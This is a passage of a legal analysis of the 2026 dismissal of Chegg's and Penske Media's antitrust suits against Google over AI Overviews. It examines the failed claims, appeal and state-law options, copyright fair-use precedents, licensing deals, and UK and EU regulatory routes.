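The companies' theory has the same weakness. If Google gets text free and its AI rivals have to pay for it, those rivals are harmed first, and OpenAI and Microsoft can afford to sue. To calculate Chegg's loss, a court would have to estimate how much stronger those rivals would otherwise have become, how many students would have switched to them, and how many of those students would then have subscribed to Chegg. The claim failed despite Penske's argument from *McCready*, the case about the insurance patient.

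Rivals such as Microsoft and OpenAI may not want to sue, though, because they also build answers from web pages and a court could decide that search engines have to pay publishers for such answers. If no rival sues, private plaintiffs might never challenge a practice that harms both publishers and competition. The Justice Department could still sue, since it does not need to show an injury of its own.

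### The publishing markets

Mehta found the market definition too vague and therefore rejected the claim that Google was trying to monopolize publishing, 久遠 reports. This went further than his March ruling, in which he assumed that a market for online news existed but found that the newspapers had not shown Google's power in it.

Courts are often reluctant to dismiss a case over market definition, because deciding which products compete usually takes evidence. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a suit by oil company employees who said their employers had shared information to hold down salaries. The lower court had thought the employees' proposed labour market implausible, but the appeals court wanted to see the facts first. A plaintiff still has to explain sensibly which products belong in the market and which do not, and Penske's definition excluded very little.

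A narrower market might not have saved the claim. Penske could have chosen entertainment news, where *Variety* and *The Hollywood Reporter* compete with a recognisable group of publications. But it would then have had to show that Google was close to dominating that market, which is hard to believe because Google employs no entertainment reporters.

Penske's other proposed markets, such as those for AI training content and for pages that search engines index, could not make up for this. Penske used them mainly to support its reciprocal dealing claim, which failed for lack of an agreement, regardless of how well Penske had defined the markets.

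### The state-law claims

The suits also claimed unjust enrichment under California law. Mehta declined to hear those claims, so he did not decide whether Google had unfairly kept a benefit it owed to publishers.

This is a common result when a federal judge dismisses the federal claims in a case early. Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of dispute, but a court hearing a federal claim may also take on a related state-law claim, partly because one trial costs less than two. That reason largely disappears once the federal claims are gone, and a federal statute lets the judge leave the rest to the state courts. The statute also pauses the filing deadline for the state-law claim while the federal case is pending and for thirty days after its dismissal, so that plaintiffs don't run out of time.

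A state court could still consider whether Google owes publishers anything, because dismissal on this ground is not a finding in Google's favour. But the court would also have to decide whether copyright law overrides the claim.

### How the grounds applied to each suit

The table shows what happened to each claim. Chegg's column is less certain because press accounts do not make fully clear which claims the company kept in its amended complaint.

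| Claim | Chegg | Penske |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | Failed: no agreement | Failed under both Sections 1 and 2: no agreement |
| Tying AI Overviews to search | Apparently not claimed | Failed: one product |
| Monopoly maintenance in general search | Failed: no antitrust standing | Failed: no antitrust standing |
| Attempted monopolization of a publishing market | Possibly dropped in June 2025; otherwise failed because the market was vague | Failed: the market was vague |
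| Monopoly leveraging | Apparently not claimed | Failed; the vague publishing market would also defeat this claim |
| Unjust enrichment | Not decided, if Chegg kept the claim | Not decided |

The differences between the suits did not change the result. The most important was Penske's tying claim, which Mehta had to dismiss for a reason he did not need in Chegg's case. Penske's internal Google documents and longer list of markets made a stronger case about Google's power and motives, but Mehta dismissed the main claim because it lacked something neither company could supply.

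The two companies had stressed in May that their suits differed from the newspapers' case, but the differences did not help them either. Mehta dismissed the reciprocal dealing claim by repeating his point from March that publishers open their sites in the hope of attracting readers, not under a deal with Google.

### Sympathy for publishers and the role of Congress

Mehta wrote that he did not treat the companies' alleged harms "lightly". He acknowledged the consequences for journalists, educators and others whose work Google "takes and repurposes without compensation", as Schwartz reports. He could have decided the motion without expressing sympathy, and his description of Google's conduct is close to the publishers' own.

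He nevertheless thought that antitrust law could not replace legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause. The A.V. Club quotes him as calling this "an issue for Congress", and adds regulators in brackets. Abu-Fadel points out that the judge did not say lawmakers should intervene. He was describing who has the power to act and did not propose a rule about payment or consent.

This view makes most sense for the losses publishers suffer because readers prefer a quick answer. Even if Google wrote its overviews entirely from licensed text, a student satisfied with one would still not visit Chegg. Antitrust law generally does not compensate a company for losing customers to a more convenient product, so protecting publishers from such losses would require new legislation.

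Innovation is a less convincing explanation for the losses that Chegg and Penske suffered because Google refused to separate search from AI. They said that only a monopolist could have made them supply text on those terms, and the Sherman Act covers abuse of monopoly power. They failed to fit the facts into a recognised violation, but that does not make their losses simply a side effect of innovation. Losing a fee that Google would have paid in a competitive market is different from losing a reader who no longer needs the page.

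The publishers' position also looks harder in light of Mehta's earlier ruling on remedies. In September 2025 he declined to order a separate opt-out from Google's AI features, partly because he had too little evidence about publishers. In September 2026 he dismissed the publishers' own suits before they could gather that evidence. The decisions are consistent, because the first concerned the remedy for Google's distribution contracts and the second whether Chegg and Penske had described a violation. Still, no court has examined in detail how Google's terms affect publishers, although Mehta has twice recognised that they are in difficulty.

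### Reactions

Reuters received no immediate comment from Chegg, Penske or Google, according to Abu-Fadel. Google had denied wrongdoing throughout.

Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers, responded most forcefully. In remarks that Schwartz quotes, he called the legal reasoning "antitrust mumbo jumbo" and said it was clear that the practical problem was a company that a court had found to be an illegal monopolist using journalism to power its AI products while sending less traffic back. He added that publishers had raised the harm in the government's case, had filed their own suits when that case did not address it, and had now lost those too.

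Kint speaks for companies with a direct interest in the outcome, and he does not mention that the government's case was about Google's distribution contracts, not its treatment of websites. But his account of what happened to the publishers' complaint is accurate. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the ruling rejects these particular legal theories but does not settle how publishers should be paid.

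### What kind of dismissal it was

Abu-Fadel reports that the companies can appeal, but does not say whether Mehta dismissed the suits with or without prejudice. A dismissal with prejudice, which Google had requested in Penske's suit, would bar a company from bringing the same claims again. A dismissal without prejudice would let it file a new suit, for instance with better facts, provided the time limit has not passed.

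A dismissal without prejudice can still be final enough to appeal. The D.C. Circuit explained the distinction in *Ciralsky v. CIA* (2004). If a judge dismisses only the complaint without prejudice, the case normally stays open so the plaintiff can file a better version, and there is nothing final to appeal. If the judge dismisses the whole action, the case in that court is over, and the plaintiff can appeal even though it might also be free to file a new suit.

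The difference matters to Penske, which had asked in February 2026 for permission to amend its complaint if Mehta found it inadequate. After a final order, a plaintiff can amend only if it first persuades the judge to reopen the judgment, which is much harder than getting permission to amend while the case is open. Under a dismissal without prejudice, Penske could instead bring a new suit, but it would need facts that its earlier complaints lacked, above all some sign that Google had offered publishers terms and that they had accepted.

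## Legal and commercial routes left after the dismissal

Chegg and Penske had 30 days to appeal once the court entered judgment. If it did so on 30 September 2026, the day of Mehta's opinion, the deadline was 30 October. Press coverage up to early December does not appear to mention an appeal, a new suit or a settlement by either company. EconoTimes covered Chegg's third-quarter results on 3 November without mentioning the lawsuit. This is only weak evidence that neither company appealed, because a notice of appeal is a short docket filing that reporters often miss.

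The deadline also has exceptions. If a company asked Mehta within 28 days to reconsider, the 30 days restart once he rules on the request. He can grant a short extension for good cause if a company asked for one by the end of November. If he never recorded the judgment in a document separate from his opinion, the 30 days would begin only in late February 2027.

### What an appeal would have to change

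On appeal, the D.C. Circuit would review the complaints without deferring to Mehta's view of them. The companies would need to write briefs but not gather evidence, so an appeal would cost far less than a trial. The lower cost matters to Chegg, which lost $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2026 and expects adjusted EBITDA of only about $1 million in the fourth.

To revive the main claim under Section 1, Chegg and Penske would need to persuade the court that a publisher agrees to Google's terms by leaving its site open under pressure. They could cite *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), in which dealers sued the company behind the Midas brand over restrictions in their franchise contracts. The Supreme Court said each dealer could claim an unlawful combination with Midas from the day he unwillingly complied. This supports treating reluctant acceptance as agreement. But the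 dealers had signed contracts, so the Court did not have to decide whether silence is acceptance, which is the harder question for the two companies.

The monopoly maintenance claim would need a broader reading of antitrust standing. The best chance is probably Penske's argument that publishers are Google's suppliers and that Google, as the dominant buyer of pages, underpays them.

Winning either point might not be enough to reverse the dismissal. An appeals court can uphold a dismissal for a reason the trial judge did not use, and Google would repeat its argument that publishers remain free to license the same text to its rivals. The companies would also have to persuade the court that they had plausibly alleged harm to competition. Their appeal would also rely on Mehta's 2024 monopoly finding, which the same court is reviewing in the government's case.

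### Unjust enrichment in state court

Mehta left the unjust enrichment claims undecided, so the companies could take them to a state court. The filing period is paused until 30 days after the dismissal, and the Supreme Court held in *Artis v. District of Columbia* (2018) that it then resumes where it left off. California courts often allow two years for claims of this kind. For a claim that arose when AI Overviews launched in May 2024, Penske would then have about eight months left, and Chegg would have about fifteen if it kept the claim in its amended complaint. Claims over the training of older models could expire sooner.

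A publisher would have to show that Google unfairly kept a benefit, but would not have to show that there was an agreement. The main risk is federal copyright law, which displaces state-law claims that concern the kind of material copyright covers and assert a right equivalent to copyright. A claim that Google copied articles and should pay for them comes very close to that description.

Penske had argued that much of Google's gain falls outside copyright because the overviews often do not resemble their sources. That argument may not save a state-law claim, because courts generally treat everything in a written work as within the scope of copyright law, even the facts, which copyright does not protect. A publisher can therefore lose its state-law claim over a fact without having a copyright claim to replace it.

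The federal appeals court that covers California has left one way to bring a state-law claim that copyright law would otherwise block. In *Montz v. Pilgrim Films* (2011), a man said he had pitched a television series about ghost hunters on the understanding that the producers would pay him if they used the idea. The court let his contract claim proceed because he was asserting a promise of payment, which copyright does not provide. A publisher could use the same argument only if it had evidence that Google had promised to pay, and neither Chegg nor Penske has pointed to such a promise. Both companies could still sue in state court, but they seem unlikely to succeed.

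### Copyright and the Ross decision

Abu-Fadel notes that Mehta's ruling does not decide whether Google's use of publishers' content infringes copyright. A publisher that sued for infringement would have to show that it owned a registered work and that Google had copied its protected expression. Google would then argue fair use, which courts assess by weighing four factors. The purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original usually matter most.

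The strongest recent decision for publishers is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross trained its legal research tool on memos that a contractor had written using headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' database, Westlaw. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence, largely because Ross had used them to make a commercial substitute for Westlaw. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld Thomson Reuters' win in 2026.

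Chegg's complaint resembles *Ross* because Chegg also alleges that a competitor used its study material to build a product that answers the same customers' questions. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, and that copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in pending AI suits almost immediately. Ross's tool pointed users to existing court opinions and never showed them the headnotes. An AI Overview is new prose with links to its sources, so Google has a better argument than Ross did that it uses the text for a new purpose. Publishers also have an argument that Thomson Reuters lacked, because the overview itself may copy their expression.

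Older rulings on search engines favour Google. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that Google could scan millions of books and show short snippets from them, partly because the snippets did not replace the books. The court gave the example of a student who looks up the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. If a snippet answers the question, the author may lose a sale, but copyright does not protect the fact the student wanted.

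This distinction would decide much of a case over AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen's experiment would help a publisher show that the overviews replace visits, but the publisher would still have to connect the lost visits to copied expression. An overview that tells a reader who won an MTV award takes a fact from *The Hollywood Reporter*, while one that follows the argument of a long review paragraph by paragraph may take much more. Chegg has a harder task than Penske because a worked solution to a chemistry problem consists largely of facts and method.

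Two developments in 2025 help publishers who object to AI summaries of their work. In a May report on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office said retrieval-augmented generation was less likely to be fair use when it produced summaries of the retrieved works, such as news articles. In November, a federal judge in New York let publishers including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic* proceed against the AI company Cohere, whose summaries allegedly followed their articles too closely. Neither the report nor the ruling binds a court hearing a case against Google, and the New York judge was ruling only on a motion to dismiss.

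Google could also argue that publishers gave it permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued over cached copies of his pages that Google then offered in search results. A court in Nevada found that he had in effect licensed the copies, because he knew of a tag that would have prevented them and chose not to use it. For 2024 and 2025, a publisher could answer that using the available tags damaged its ordinary search listing. That answer is weaker for the period after August 2026, when Google extended its AI opt-out switch to all websites.

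Google could argue that Chegg and Penske are barred from bringing copyright claims now because they should have included them in 2025. Other publishers do not face this obstacle. A final judgment on the merits usually bars a second suit over the same events, even under a different law, if the plaintiff could have raised the claim the first time. A dismissal like Mehta's counts as such a judgment unless the order says otherwise. However, the Supreme Court said in *Lucky Brand v. Marcel* (2020) that an earlier judgment generally does not bar claims over later conduct, so a suit limited to overviews that Google generated after the antitrust complaints would be safer.

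Copyright registration is also easier for Penske than for Chegg. Since 2024 the Copyright Office has let news websites register a month of updates together, but Chegg's archive does not qualify as news. A company that registers its work in time can seek up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, without proving its losses, so registration could determine whether a suit is worth bringing.

### Payment from Google

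Licensing deals with Google could bring publishers money without a lawsuit. Rao cites *The Information*'s view that the ruling leaves publishers few other options, but this is overstated because they also have the copyright route. According to Abu-Fadel, Google is testing payments to publishers when their content "significantly contributes" to some of its AI answers. She does not name the participants or explain how Google measures a significant contribution.

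In December 2025, Google announced that it would pay news publishers, including *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and the *Washington Post*, to take part in a pilot of AI features in Google News. If Google chooses partners for the newer test in the same way, Penske has a fair chance of joining and Chegg has little.

Even if Google admitted education companies, its rule for when to pay could exclude most of Chegg's pages. Suppose an overview solves a chemistry problem using five websites that all give the same solution. The overview would be the same without any one of them, so if Google paid only for what a page adds that the others don't, it would owe all five nothing. An exclusive story in *Variety* would qualify at first because no other page could replace it. Chegg would do better under a rule based on how much of each page the overview uses.

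Chegg might do better selling access to material Google cannot crawl. In January 2025, Google agreed to pay the Associated Press for a feed of current news for its Gemini chatbot, and in 2024 it reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for structured access to its posts. Both deals gave Google more than the open web provides. Any solutions Chegg keeps closed to Googlebot could have similar value, although their price has probably fallen as AI models have become better at solving homework problems.

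A publisher negotiating with Google can now threaten to leave AI Overviews without leaving search. This is a small threat from a single site, because Google can draw on others. A joint threat would be stronger, but competitors who agree to withhold their content may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which Congress considered several times from 2018 but did not pass, would have let news publishers bargain collectively. It would not have covered a homework company like Chegg.

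### Britain and the European Union

Regulators in Britain and the European Union can act on publishers' complaints without asking whether Google and a website made a deal. In April, The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) reported that European regulators were considering opt-outs.

A 2024 law lets Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set rules for the future behaviour of technology companies that it finds have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA made that finding about Google's general search services, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, in October 2025. It can therefore impose these rules, called conduct requirements, on Google if they are proportionate and serve aims such as fair dealing.

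In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features such as AI Overviews and to credit publishers properly in AI results. The proposal gave publishers control over their content but no right to payment. Google began testing its opt-out switch in Britain five months later. That timing suggests the pressure worked, but it does not show that the CMA has made the requirement binding. Publishers can sue if Google breaches a binding requirement, but Google can withdraw a control it offers voluntarily.

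On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under ordinary competition law into whether Google had abused a dominant position by using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting publishers refuse that use and still appear in search. The investigation also covers videos that people upload to YouTube. It has no legal deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have reached a decision by early December 2026.

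The Commission has to show that Google is dominant and that its conduct was abusive. It does not need to find an agreement between companies, which a separate article of the EU treaty covers, and as a regulator it does not need to prove antitrust standing. The treaty's examples of abuse include imposing unfair trading conditions. American law has no close equivalent, since Section 2 of the Sherman Act does not forbid a monopolist from demanding harsh terms unless the conduct damages competition.

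| | Mehta's court | CMA | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central question | Did Google and publishers agree to trade content for traffic? | Does Google's market position justify rules on how it treats publishers? | Did Google abuse its dominance by imposing unfair terms? |
| Is an agreement necessary? | Yes, for the main claim | No | No |
| Possible benefit to publishers | Triple damages and a court order | Control over AI uses, and credit | Changed terms, and help with later damages claims |
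| Main steps | Suits dismissed in September 2026 | Requirement proposed in January 2026 | Investigation opened in December 2025 |

The Commission still has to explain what makes the terms unfair. In a 1974 case about the Belgian music rights society SABAM, the EU's highest court said a dominant body could abuse its position by imposing obligations on its members that its work did not require. The Commission could similarly ask why Google needed permission to use a page in AI answers in order to list it in search results. Google would find that hard to answer for the period before it introduced its opt-out switch, because the switch shows that it can separate the two uses. But the Commission may also decide that, with the switch available, publishers need no further protection.

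In March 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments about paying news publishers. One breach was using their content for its Bard chatbot without telling them. The commitments rested on a special right for press publishers in EU copyright law, so a homework site such as Chegg could not rely on the case.

If the Commission finds an abuse, publishers could use its decision as proof of the violation when they seek damages in European courts. They would still have to prove their own losses, and only losses from European readers would count. Most of Chegg's subscribers were in the United States, so even a complete victory in Europe would not remedy most of its reported harm.
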